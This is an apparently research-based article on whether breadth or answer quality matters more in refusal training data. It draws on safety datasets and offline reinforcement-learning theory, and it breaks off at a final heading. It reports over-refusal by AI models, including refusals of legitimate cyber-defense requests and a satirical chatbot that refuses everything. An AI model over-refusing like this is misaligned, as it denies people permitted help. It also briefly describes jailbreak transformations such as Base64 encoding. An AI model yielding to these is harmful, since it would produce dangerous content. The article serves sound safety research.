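# Coverage versus quality in safety fine-tuning and refusal training data

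## The choice a safety data budget forces

Safety fine-tuning is further training that gets a language model to handle harmful or risky requests as its developer intends. Without it, a model that has learned to follow instructions will follow many malicious ones too. Developers therefore train the model on examples of the behavior they want. In refusal training, the data pairs each harmful request with an answer that declines it. These examples cost money because somebody has to write, generate, check or throw away each one. A developer with a fixed budget can buy coverage, meaning more topics, phrasings and situations, or quality, meaning better answers to fewer requests. Researchers still don't know which makes a model safer.

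Suppose a team has time to write 1,000 examples if it writes each one quickly. It wants to cover eight areas of harm, ten languages and ten styles of phrasing, from a blunt question to a request presented as fiction. That gives 800 combinations, so writing one example of each takes most of that time, and most of the answers will be the same stock apology. Alternatively, the team can write 250 prompts, nearly all in English, and spend four times as long on each. A specialist drafts the answer, a colleague reviews it, and the final text explains what is wrong with that particular request.

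A thousand examples is a realistic budget. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how safety sets for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, shrank from 40,000 examples in SafeChain to about 1,000 in more recent sets. Safety datasets in general are still large, according to *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026). Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, built one of the thousand-example sets. They collected 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates until 40,961 remained. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered each one with a written safety policy in view, and another model, GPT-4o, graded the results. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three criteria, and the researchers cut those to 1,000 while keeping a balance of sources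 and harm categories. Nearly all the effort went into making the data, since training an 8-billion-parameter model on it took only 45 minutes on eight graphics processors.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a choice close to the team's. They trained one copy of an open reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions, each answered with a short, fixed passage of thinking and an immediate refusal. They trained another copy on 1,000 harmful questions from SafeChain, with long reasoning before each answer. The original model gave harmful answers to 60.4% of test questions, compared with 0.8% after training on the template refusals and 30.8% after training on the reasoned answers. But average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5% with the templates, and to 56.3% with the reasoned answers. The results don't establish that templates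 are the better choice for safety, because a model rather than a specialist wrote the SafeChain answers, and the template set drew its questions from the same family of data as the test, which probably improved its safety result.

### What one example contains

Every safety example has at least a prompt and a response. For *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) made theirs from red-team data, conversations in which people had tried to get a model to behave harmfully. GPT-3.5-turbo turned one question, "How do I break into a house?", into an instruction to write a step-by-step guide to doing so. It also wrote the response, which apologizes, appeals to the law and offers help with something legal instead. The researchers then reviewed the responses by hand.

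*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) divides even a short refusal into the refusal statement, a stock phrase that declines, and the rationale, which gives the reason. Data for reasoning models add a reasoning trace. In STAR-1, this trace comes before the answer and contains reasoning about the relevant safety policy rules. Preference data add one or more worse responses to the same prompt.

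Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the prompt and one given response. The model assigns a probability to each token of that response (a token is a word or piece of a word), given the prompt and the tokens before it, and training adjusts the model to raise those probabilities. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, SFT minimizes

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi$ is the model. Nothing in this formula separates the important part of an answer from the boilerplate. If 800 of 1,000 responses open with the same apology, training pushes up the probability of that apology 800 times over. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* found that models with this sort of training kept repeating the templates and refused harmless requests.

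Developers usually mix refusals with other training data. Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a Brazilian-Portuguese model trained on a mix of refusals, general data and helpful answers to harmless requests, to keep it from becoming a "blind refuser".

Preference training needs a comparison. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, had a small model, Alpaca-7B, write several answers to each harmful question. Crowdworkers checked every answer against 14 categories of harm and then ranked the answers twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. A ranking breaks down into pairs of a better and a worse answer. One way to use the pairs is to train a separate reward model, which predicts the answer people would prefer, and then to train the language model by reinforcement learning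 to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Write $y_w$ for the better answer, $y_l$ for the worse one, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen copy of the model from before this training. DPO minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

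where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one, compared with the frozen copy. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to that copy. A pair thus contains something that an SFT example lacks, an instance of what not to do. It also contains the labelers' uncertainty: in the larger release of BeaverTails, the crowdworkers' agreement rate on harmlessness rankings was only 61%.

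### Two kinds of coverage, and quality

"Coverage" can refer to prompts or responses. Prompt coverage is how fully the data represent the requests and situations that arise in use. Response coverage is how fully they represent the possible answers to a given prompt. Response quality is how closely the answers, including the reasons they give, match the behavior the developer wants. A dataset can be good on one of these and poor on the others.

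The pool from which Wang and colleagues cut STAR-1 has wide prompt coverage. Its 40,961 requests come from human writers, from models and from fill-in templates, and they span eight categories of harm. But each request has a single answer, so the pool contains no record of other ways to respond, and fewer than 6% of the answers earned full marks. (That is a strict bar, and an answer that missed it was not necessarily a bad one.)

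BeaverTails has the response coverage that this pool lacks. Its first release holds 7,774 prompts and 30,207 question-answer pairs. Three-quarters of the prompts have three different answers, and nearly all the rest have six or more. Ji and colleagues generated the answers with Alpaca-7B at a high sampling temperature, which makes its output more varied. The answers would be very poor examples for a model to imitate, since annotators judged 57% of the question-answer pairs unsafe. But the unsafe answers are useful for preference training, where they supply the worse answer in many preference pairs. The prompts are less varied than their number suggests, because they are all opening questions from red-team collections, about 14 words long on average.

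Kim and Kim tested the effect of answer quality with very little coverage of either kind. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful prompts with one answer each, alongside 1,024 general examples, and changed only the form of the safety answers. When the answers opened with a refusal statement followed by a rationale, the model complied with 39% of the prompts in a test of benign look-alikes, which are harmless requests that share the wording of harmful ones. Compliance on the same test rose to 80% when they dropped the refusal statement and had the rationale name the requested act, for instance by describing counterfeiting money as illegal instead of referring to "this kind of behavior". Compliance with harmful requests also rose slightly, from 2% to 4% on one test and from 2% to 5% on another. Since the prompts were identical and each had one answer throughout, the gain must come from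 the answers themselves.

A team with 1,000 slots could therefore fill them with 250 prompts and four sampled answers to each, or with 1,000 prompts and one template answer to each, and the two datasets would be quite different. This also limits what anyone can learn from loosely comparing "diverse" and "high-quality" data. Huang and colleagues changed the questions and the answers together, so we cannot tell from their result which change mattered.

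### Attack success and over-refusal

To check a trained model, developers try harmful prompts on it. Some are plain requests. Others are jailbreaks, harmful requests reworded or framed so that the model fails to refuse them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a jailbreak as a transformation of a base prompt. It might append an order to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", or rewrite the request in Base64, a scheme for encoding data as ordinary characters. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts, transformed or not, that draw a harmful answer. With base prompts $P_1,\dots,P_n$, a transformation $\tau$, a model $L$, and a judge $J$ that returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise,

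$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i));\,P_i\big).$$

Every symbol in that formula stands for a choice, so the same model will have a different rate with different base prompts, a more lenient judge, or a rule that counts the best of many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such differences make many published comparisons invalid. They add that most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusal, an assumption that other researchers increasingly dispute.

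Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which the model refuses a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. The widely used test for it is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which has 250 safe prompts, on topics such as shooting a photo or killing time, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Definitions vary here as well, and *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counts partial refusals of safe prompts along with full ones. Over-refusal can have serious consequences. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorized cyber-defense competition. The requests were all legitimate, but models refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 30.5% for prompts containing a term such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% for equivalent prompts without such words.

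Attack success rate and over-refusal rate each mean little alone. *The world's most responsible AI model* is the website of GOODY-2, a satirical chatbot that refuses everything. When asked for the sum of 2 and 2, it declines on the grounds that an answer would support a "human-centric numerical modeling system". In KUNC's *Introducing the new chatbot called Goody-2* (2024), its makers, Brian Moore and Mike Lacher of the Los Angeles art studio Brain, called it entirely responsible. On XSTest, a model like this would refuse all 200 unsafe prompts, for a perfect attack success rate of 0%, but it would also refuse all 250 safe prompts, for an over-refusal rate of 100%. A model that never refuses would get the opposite scores, and would look perfect to anyone who measured only over-refusal.

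Researchers face the same problem. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) says that a drop in attack success "means nothing without its false-positive cost". *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) left one of its control experiments unresolved because a model that refused indiscriminately would have satisfied every safety metric in the study. Huang and colleagues measured harmful answers and reasoning accuracy but not over-refusal, so the template-trained model's 0.8% rate of harmful answers may partly reflect refusals of anything that looks sensitive. The model did not refuse everything, since it still solved 49% of the problems on a mathematics test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results for harmful and benign requests side by side. The model rarely over-refused, but it handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models.

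### The parallel with offline reinforcement learning

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have proved theorems about a version of the team's problem. Reinforcement learning normally means learning to act by trying things out and receiving rewards, but the offline kind learns only from a fixed record of past situations, actions and rewards. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) places such records on a range from expert data to uniform coverage. Expert data records somebody who already acts well, so imitation learning, which copies the recorded actions, works. A record with uniform coverage includes every situation and every action, even actions that no competent person would choose. A ratio called the concentrability coefficient measures how far a record departs from what a good policy would do, and pessimistic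 algorithms lower the estimated value of actions that rarely appear in the record.

The contextual bandit is the setting closest to a single exchange with a chatbot. The learner sees a situation and picks one action, then receives a reward, and the interaction ends. For a chatbot, the prompt is the situation, the whole response is the action, and the developer's judgment of the response is the reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so a language model is a policy over responses. In these terms, SFT on vetted answers is imitation learning. The rankings in BeaverTails record several actions in the same situation and roughly indicate which earned more reward.

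In both fields, the test comes afterwards and may include situations missing from the record. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a model trained on STAR-1 responded safely to every direct harmful request, but 45% of its answers were unsafe when it had to infer the harmful aim from scattered fragments.

In the same terms, the team's cheap option, a thousand varied prompts each paired with a template refusal, covers many situations but records only one action. Rashidinejad and colleagues would not call that uniform coverage, because the data doesn't show what happens when a model complies, partly complies or redirects the user to something better. If refusing is right for every prompt, the set is closer to expert data with few examples of each situation, and the quality of the expert depends on the template refusal.

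## What offline reinforcement learning proves about expert and broad data

Expert data and broad data differ by degree, and the concentrability coefficient measures the degree. Take a policy $\pi$. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the share of the time that this policy meets situation $s$ and takes action $a$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the data that shows the same pair. Rashidinejad and colleagues define the coefficient $C^{\pi}$ as the smallest number that satisfies

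$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^{\pi} \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

The coefficient is the largest ratio across all pairs, so one badly represented pair is enough to make it large. It equals 1 when the data match the policy exactly, and it cannot be lower because both sets of shares add up to 1. If the policy would do something that never appears in the data, the coefficient is infinite.

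For a single exchange with a chatbot the formula gets simpler. Write $\rho(s)$ for the share of real requests that are of kind $s$, and $\pi^{\star}(s)$ for the best response to them. (Many differently worded answers may be equally good, and here they count as one.) The coefficient of the best policy is then

$$C^{\star} = \max_s \frac{\rho(s)}{\mu(s,\pi^{\star}(s))} = \max_s \left[\frac{\rho(s)}{\mu(s)} \times \frac{1}{\mu(\pi^{\star}(s)\mid s)}\right].$$

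The right-hand version only splits the denominator, but this separates prompt coverage from answer quality, which a developer pays for separately. The ratio $\rho(s)/\mu(s)$ depends on prompt coverage and is high when a kind of request is common in use but rare in the data. The other factor depends on answer quality, since $\mu(\pi^{\star}(s)\mid s)$ is the share of recorded answers to that request that are right.

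Suppose questions about drug doses make up 4% of real requests but only 1% of the training set, and half of the recorded answers to them are good. The ratio for these questions is 8, which is a factor of 4 for the shortage of questions times a factor of 2 for the shortage of good answers. Fixing every bad answer would halve the ratio to 4, and adding questions with equally good answers until they made up 4% of the set would cut it to 2. In this theory both shortages raise the ratio in the same way, so which one to fix first depends on which is worse. For a BeaverTails prompt with the average share of unsafe answers, 57%, the answer factor would be about 2.3 even if every safe answer counted as good.

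### All-policy and single-policy coverage

A dataset has single-policy coverage when the coefficient is finite, and preferably small, for one good policy. It has all-policy coverage when a single finite bound on the coefficient holds for every policy the learner might consider, including very bad ones.

All-policy coverage requires a lot of data. With one situation and 100 possible actions, at least one action must have 1% of the records or less. Some policy always takes that action, so the largest coefficient is at least 100 however the team collects the data. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) gives the example of Go, where players can reach almost any position under some policy. Data spread evenly over all positions would satisfy the condition, but the coefficient and the amount of data needed would both grow with the number of positions.

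*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes a process that branches at every step, with paths that never rejoin. With $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the largest coefficient is at least $A^H$ for any dataset, which is more than a million for two actions and 20 steps. A well-designed dataset can keep the coefficient small in some other processes, notably those in which a few underlying factors govern all the transitions, but there is no guarantee of having such a process or such a dataset.

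Older guarantees needed all-policy coverage because the methods estimated the value of every candidate policy from the data and chose the one with the highest estimate. A single large overestimate can determine the choice, so the guarantee only works if every estimate is accurate, even for policies that nobody would want.

Rashidinejad and colleagues show how choosing the action with the highest average reward can fail even with very favorable data. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5 and makes up most of the data. Each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of these appears in the data only once and happened to give 1, its average is perfect and the method selects it. A larger dataset does not remove the problem in the worst case. They prove that for any dataset size of 500 records or more, there is a problem in which the best action makes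 up over 90% of the data and the method still loses almost 0.3 in expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, use the term "spurious correlation" for the error that arises when the same data are used to estimate the value of each action and to pick the best one. The estimate for an action chosen in advance is right on average, but the estimate for the winning action tends to be too high. The error grows with the number of candidates. If 20 poor options each succeed half the time and each is tried four times, there is about a 72% chance that at least one has a perfect record.

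### The lower-confidence-bound rule

Pessimism deals with this by lowering each estimate more when less evidence supports it. The simplest version is the lower-confidence-bound rule. It averages the rewards from the $N(a)$ trials of each action $a$ to get an estimate $\hat r(a)$, then subtracts a penalty $b(a)$ that shrinks as $N(a)$ grows. The rule chooses the action with the highest $\hat r(a)-b(a)$.

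The penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of independent trials is likely to stray from the true mean. For rewards between 0 and 1, the true mean lies above $\hat r(a)-b(a)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$b(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N(a)}}.$$

Say option A has averaged 0.80 over 1,000 trials and option B has averaged 1.00 over four. At 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3.0. The penalty for A is $\sqrt{3.0/2000}$, or about 0.04, and the penalty for B is $\sqrt{3.0/8}$, or about 0.61. Subtracting the penalties leaves A with 0.76 and B with 0.39, so the cautious rule chooses A, while the highest-average method would choose B. The rule would switch to B only if B had a perfect record over at least 27 trials.

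Rashidinejad and colleagues use a slightly larger penalty so that the limits hold for all actions at once and in both directions. In this example the penalty is about 0.05 for A and 0.74 for B, so A scores higher than B by a wider margin. An action with no trials gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1, so it scores far below both.

B may of course be the better option, and then the rule has made a mistake. Its advantage is what it guarantees about A. Jiang and Xie give a proof that takes one line. Write $R(a)$ for an action's true mean, $R^-(a)$ for its lower bound and $\hat a$ for the action that the rule selects. As long as the bounds hold, for any action $a$ that we care to compare,

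$$R(a)-R(\hat a)\;\le\; R(a)-R^-(\hat a)\;\le\; R(a)-R^-(a).$$

The first inequality holds because the true mean of the selected action is at least its lower bound, and the second because the selected action has the highest lower bound. The right-hand side depends only on $a$, so errors in estimating the other actions don't affect it, however badly the data cover them. For option A, the right-hand side is at most about 0.08 if A's average is within 0.04 of the truth, so the rule cannot do much worse than A.

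The same reasoning works for policies, and this is how pessimism gets by with single-policy coverage. Jiang and Xie set out two guarantees for problems too large to list situation by situation. Without pessimism, the loss relative to a good policy is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\max_{\pi} C^{\pi}}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. With pessimism, the coefficient of the good policy replaces the maximum over all policies. (Both bounds also have a factor for the number of candidates and for the length of the interaction.) The number of examples needed for a given guarantee therefore grows in proportion to the coefficient. If the worst policy has a coefficient of a million and the good one has a coefficient of 2, pessimism reduces the number by a factor of 500,000.

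If the data cover a decent policy but not the best one, the guarantee still holds with the decent policy as the comparison.

Cautious methods differ in which worst case they optimize. The rule above maximizes the lowest reward consistent with the data. Jiang and Xie point out that minimizing the worst possible regret, meaning the shortfall from the best policy, can lead to a different choice from the same data. Another option is to maximize the worst-case improvement over an existing policy, which ensures that the learned policy is never worse than the existing one, provided that the truth is among the possibilities the method considers. A developer changing a deployed system may care more about that guarantee than about the distance from an unknown optimum.

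### From expert data to uniform data

Rashidinejad and colleagues worked out how the guarantee changes as the data move away from expert behavior. For a contextual bandit with $S$ situations (at least two) and $N$ examples, the cautious rule's expected loss relative to the best policy is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^{\star}-1)}{N}}+\frac{S}{N},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that no other method has a better rate in the worst case, and the rule achieves it without knowing $C^{\star}$.

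With 50 situations and 5,000 examples, pure expert data has $C^{\star}=1$, so the square-root term is zero and the bound is 50/5,000, or 0.01. A dataset with one wrong answer for every right one has $C^{\star}=2$, which makes the square-root term 0.10 and the bound 0.11. If the team recorded ten candidate answers equally often for every request, and exactly one was right, $C^{\star}$ would be 10.

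| Data | $C^{\star}$ | Bound at N = 5,000 | Bound at N = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure expert | 1 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Nearly expert | 1.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Half right answers | 2 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Ten answers, evenly spread | 10 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

Quadrupling the data cuts the bound for expert data to a quarter, but only about halves it for the half-right and evenly spread sets. The team would need about 510,000 half-right examples, roughly a hundred times as many as it started with, to lower the bound from 0.11 to 0.01. In this setting, a small amount of expert data therefore lowers the bound as much as a great deal of mixed data.

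These figures can be used to compare datasets but not to predict error rates, because the constants in the proof are huge. For an answer with 100 trials, the proved version of the rule for several situations would subtract a penalty of about 17 from the average reward, even though rewards only run from 0 to 1. The comparison also assumes that somebody already knows the right answers. Uniform data only require somebody who can score the answers, and they may be the only kind of data available for a policy question on which reviewers disagree.

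The square-root term in the bound is the loss from having to tell good actions from bad ones, and it disappears for pure expert data because there are no bad actions to rule out. The term $S/N$ is what Rashidinejad and colleagues call missing mass, the loss in situations where the best action never appears in the data.

Missing mass comes mostly from rare requests. Suppose one kind of request makes up nearly all use, and each of the other 49 kinds comes up once in 5,000 requests. A random sample of 5,000 has about a 37% chance of missing any given rare kind, and the kinds it misses account for about 0.4% of use on average. Only examples of the rare kinds can reduce that share, however good the answers to the common request are.

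The theorem assumes that the examples are drawn at random, but a team writing safety data can choose them. If the team had a list of the 50 kinds, it could write one correct answer for each and have no missing mass with 50 examples, well within a budget of 1,000. No such list exists for real requests.

### Why copying needs cleaner data

The guarantees so far are for methods that use recorded rewards. Rashidinejad and colleagues show how much weaker the guarantees are for a method that only copies the recorded actions. Their copying rule takes the most common action in each situation. When there is one situation and the right action makes up more than half of the data, the rule's expected loss shrinks exponentially with the number of examples.

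With two or more situations, the copying rule can keep failing however much data the team collects. At $C^{\star}=1.2$, five-sixths of all recorded answers could be right while the wrong answer is still slightly more common in a fifth of the situations. The copying rule would get that fifth wrong, for a loss of at least 0.2. The cautious rule can avoid this failure with the same data because it uses the rewards.

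SFT on unchecked answers has much the same weakness, because its data doesn't mark which answers were good. If a model writes most of the answers and handles one kind of request badly, a larger set from the same model will contain the same mistake more often. This is a good theoretical reason to check answers before SFT, as Wang and colleagues did for STAR-1. The overall error rate is a poor guide to the loss, which depends on whether the errors cluster.

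For interactions with many steps, the results are similar but less complete. The bound grows steeply with the length of the interaction. When the data are nearly but not quite expert, the performance that Rashidinejad and colleagues prove for the cautious rule also falls short of the limit they prove for any method. They conjecture that the rule is as good as any method there too.

### Behavior that the data lack

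Jin and colleagues drop the coverage assumption. They require only that the recorded rewards and next situations come from the real environment. The data collector could have chosen the actions in any way, even to mislead the learner.

Their method, pessimistic value iteration, works backward from the last step of an interaction. At each step $h$ it estimates how much reward will follow from each action, and subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h$ large enough to cover the likely error of that estimate. It then takes the best remaining action. If the penalties do cover the errors, the loss relative to the best policy $\pi^{\star}$ is at most

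$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{\star}}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The expectation is over the best policy's path, so the sum includes only the penalties on that path. When there are only a few possible situations and each action leads to a predictable next one, the penalty at each step shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the best policy's move appears in the data. Adding records of other moves, however many, does not change the bound.

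Jin and colleagues call this an oracle property, because the bound is nearly what it would be if somebody had told the learner in advance which moves mattered. It also means the learned policy can outperform the people or programs that produced the data. Even if they usually made a poor move, the method can pick out the good one if they made it often enough.

A team does not need broad data to match a good policy that its data already cover. It can do so without examples of bad behavior if the method has a sound penalty or the data contain only the good behavior.

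The same paper also proves a lower bound. For any method, there is a problem and a dataset on which its expected loss, relative to the uncertainty along the best policy's path, is at least a fixed constant. The lower bound matches the upper one except for logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the interaction. If the data contain little information about what the best policy would do, the possible loss is large, and no algorithm can remove it for all problems.

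To see why, suppose the data contains only action 1, which gives a reward of 0.5. The untried action 2 gives 1 in one world and 0 in another. Both worlds produce the same data, so a method has to behave identically in both. Always taking action 1 falls 0.5 short of the best action in the first world, and always taking action 2 falls 0.5 short in the second. Choosing by coin toss falls 0.25 short on average in each, and no method can do better in both.

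The lower bound means that no method can be guaranteed to guess right, though one may still do so. If every recorded answer to an ambiguous medical question is a template refusal, the fine-tuning data cannot show whether a careful, helpful answer would be better or worse than refusing. A model may well give the helpful answer anyway, but it must do so because of something other than those data, such as what it learned before fine-tuning.

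### Situations that the data do not contain

The bound with $S/N$ treats every situation as separate. A learner that sees a hundred correct refusals of one request learns nothing about the next request, even if the two differ by a single word. Read literally, the theorem would require a developer to include every request that anybody will make. It cannot explain why a model trained on 1,000 harmful prompts refuses other harmful prompts, because generalization has to come from an assumption about how situations resemble each other.

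Theorists usually supply this through features, which are numbers describing a situation and an action. The earlier team had 800 combinations of eight harm areas, ten languages and ten styles. If the value of refusing were the sum of one number for the area, one for the language and one for the style, then 28 numbers would describe all 800 combinations, and a few dozen well-chosen examples could determine them. Jiang and Xie show that with linear features, the data only have to cover the directions in feature space that a good policy uses. The feature-based coefficient can be finite even when missing combinations make the ordinary one infinite.

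But if some style disguised harm in one language and not in the others, adding the separate contributions of style and language would give the wrong value, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The developer would need examples of that style in that language. How much prompt coverage a developer needs therefore depends on how the model represents requests, which the developer does not choose directly and cannot easily inspect.

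For a single exchange, the model mainly needs to be able to represent the reward function. Longer interactions require more, because the learner updates its estimate for each step using its estimate for the next, and errors can compound. A common extra condition is Bellman completeness, which means that updating any function the model can represent produces another function it can represent. Che collects results on which combinations of conditions are enough for learning with linear features, meaning that the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the number of features, steps and actions, and with the accuracy required.

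| What the features can represent | What the data cover | How the data arose | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The values of all policies | All feature directions | No condition | No |
| The values of all policies | All policies | No condition | No |
| The values of all policies | All policies | Complete runs of a policy | Yes |
| Every Bellman update within the class | All policies | No condition | Yes |
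| The transitions and rewards themselves | One good policy | Complete runs of a policy | Yes |

The second row shows that even data covering every policy can be insufficient if the representation is too weak and the examples are isolated steps. Coverage of one good policy can be enough if the representation is strong. The last row is one such case, and Che lists another, in which the features satisfy Bellman completeness and the rewards are linear and deterministic. Under the weaker condition that the model can represent the values of the one policy in question, Jiang and Xie report that data covering this policy are not enough, in general, even to estimate how well it performs.

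Most of these guarantees don't cover large neural networks. Pessimistic value iteration needs a reliable estimate of uncertainty for every situation and action, and Jiang and Xie say these are hard to get beyond the linear case. A common workaround treats the network's last layer as fixed features and computes the linear penalty from those, but the proof then no longer holds. Jiang and Xie's other main pessimistic method requires an optimization that is hard to do with neural networks.

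Another difficulty is that a chatbot often doesn't know a user's purpose, so the learner may have to treat the whole conversation so far as the situation. The ratios between the policy's probability of each response and the data's then multiply across turns. If a good policy is twice as likely as the data to give the right response at each of ten turns, the ratio for the whole conversation is 1,024. A dataset that covers single exchanges well can therefore cover long conversations very poorly.

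The guarantees also assume that requests come from a fixed source, whereas people who write jailbreaks search for requests that a model handles badly. Jiang and Xie report that in offline learning for games where one player's gain is the other's loss, data covering two excellent players facing each other are not enough to learn good play. It is sufficient for the data to cover each player's best strategy against everything the opponent might try.

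Jailbreaking is only loosely a game of this kind, and no theorem about such games applies to it directly. Still, the result suggests that the case for expert data is weakest when a developer expects attackers. Excellent answers to ordinary harmful requests show how a model should behave when nobody is trying to get around its safeguards. A developer who expects attacks has reason to collect many different kinds, even if one good answer to each is enough.

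## What the theory says once the policy is a language model

A language model can answer a prompt with any string of tokens, so no dataset can include every action. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible answers exactly 20 tokens long, but most prompts in BeaverTails have only three answers. Researchers have therefore had to work out which results on coverage and pessimism still hold when the policy is a language model and the data are pairs of better and worse answers.

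Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compared DPO with online reinforcement learning. The online method uses a separate reward model to score new answers that the language model writes during training. Both methods have the same stated goal, a high reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference model, which is the frozen copy from before this training. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

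$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

This is zero when the two models agree, and large when the trained model often gives answers that the reference model hardly ever gives.

In Song and colleagues' analysis, the answers in the data come from the reference model, so an answer the model rarely gives is also rare in the data. They define two coverage conditions relative to this model. Global coverage applies all-policy coverage to answers, with a single constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ that limits the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for every policy, every answer and every prompt that occurs. Local coverage requires such a limit only for policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model.

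A trained DPO model implies a reward for each answer, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. If $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of these implied rewards on the reference model's answers, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For online reinforcement learning, the smaller local constant replaces the global one if the reward model's scores stay within fixed limits. This condition is mild because developers often clip or normalize the scores.

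Global coverage is a very demanding condition for a language model. As in the earlier example with 100 actions, the constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ must be at least as large as the number of possible answers, so it is at least $10^{94}$. It is still finite, because a language model gives every string some probability, but a bound multiplied by a number that large guarantees nothing.

### Three answers, two of them compared

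To see what goes wrong, suppose a harmful prompt has three possible answers: a refusal that gives a reason, full instructions, and an apology followed by most of the instructions. The data compare only the first two, and the labelers prefer the refusal. The table shows a reference model and two models that DPO might produce from it, with $\beta=1$.

| Model | Refusal | Instructions | Apology, then instructions | DPO loss | KL divergence |
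|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 2.10 |

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the two compared answers' probabilities, relative to the same ratio in the reference model. A and B both make the refusal twice as likely as the instructions, so their losses are identical. Yet B gives a harmful answer 98% of the time. The loss does not stop probability from moving to an answer that nobody judged.

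Online training would treat the two models differently. Nearly every answer B writes is the third one, so the penalty applies to B immediately, and B's divergence is about 40 times as large as A's. But the reward model also has to score this answer without training on any judgment of it. If it overrated the answer by enough, online training would choose B too, which is why the theorem needs limits on the scores.

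The proof that DPO can fail uses a similar case, in which the reference model never gives the third answer. Suppose the trained model's implied rewards for the first two answers are each too low by 0.01, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Their probabilities are then about 10% too small. Since probabilities must sum to 1, the missing 10% goes to the third answer, and the KL divergence is infinite. Song and colleagues prove only that such a model is among those that fit the data well. Actual training starts at the reference model and takes a limited number of steps, so it may never reach such a model.

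Still, researchers have often seen DPO lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers, which raises the probability of other answers. That can be good or bad. In one simulation, Song and colleagues described 100 possible answers by 16 shared features and provided 10,000 comparisons among the first 50. The best answer was outside those 50, and both DPO and online training correctly raised its probability. When they treated 500 answers as unrelated and provided comparisons for only half of them, DPO raised the average probability of the other half, although the data contained no information about the quality of those answers. A real model is closer to the simulation with shared features, but it is hard to check whether its features put a disguised instruction nearer to a refusal or to an open instruction.

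Adding a third answer to the data is a more dependable fix. On a new pair that ranks the refusal above the apology with instructions, model B has a loss of 5.4 and model A has a loss of 0.56. So for DPO, several varied answers to one prompt can help more than another copy of the comparison between a refusal and full compliance.

Song and colleagues also added the online penalty to DPO. Their method, HyPO, has the model write new answers during training, but only to calculate the KL penalty, so nobody needs to judge them. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44% to 51%, as judged by GPT-4, and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Full online reinforcement learning still did better in comparable experiments. These results support the theory for summarization, but refusals might behave differently.

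### The coverage principle

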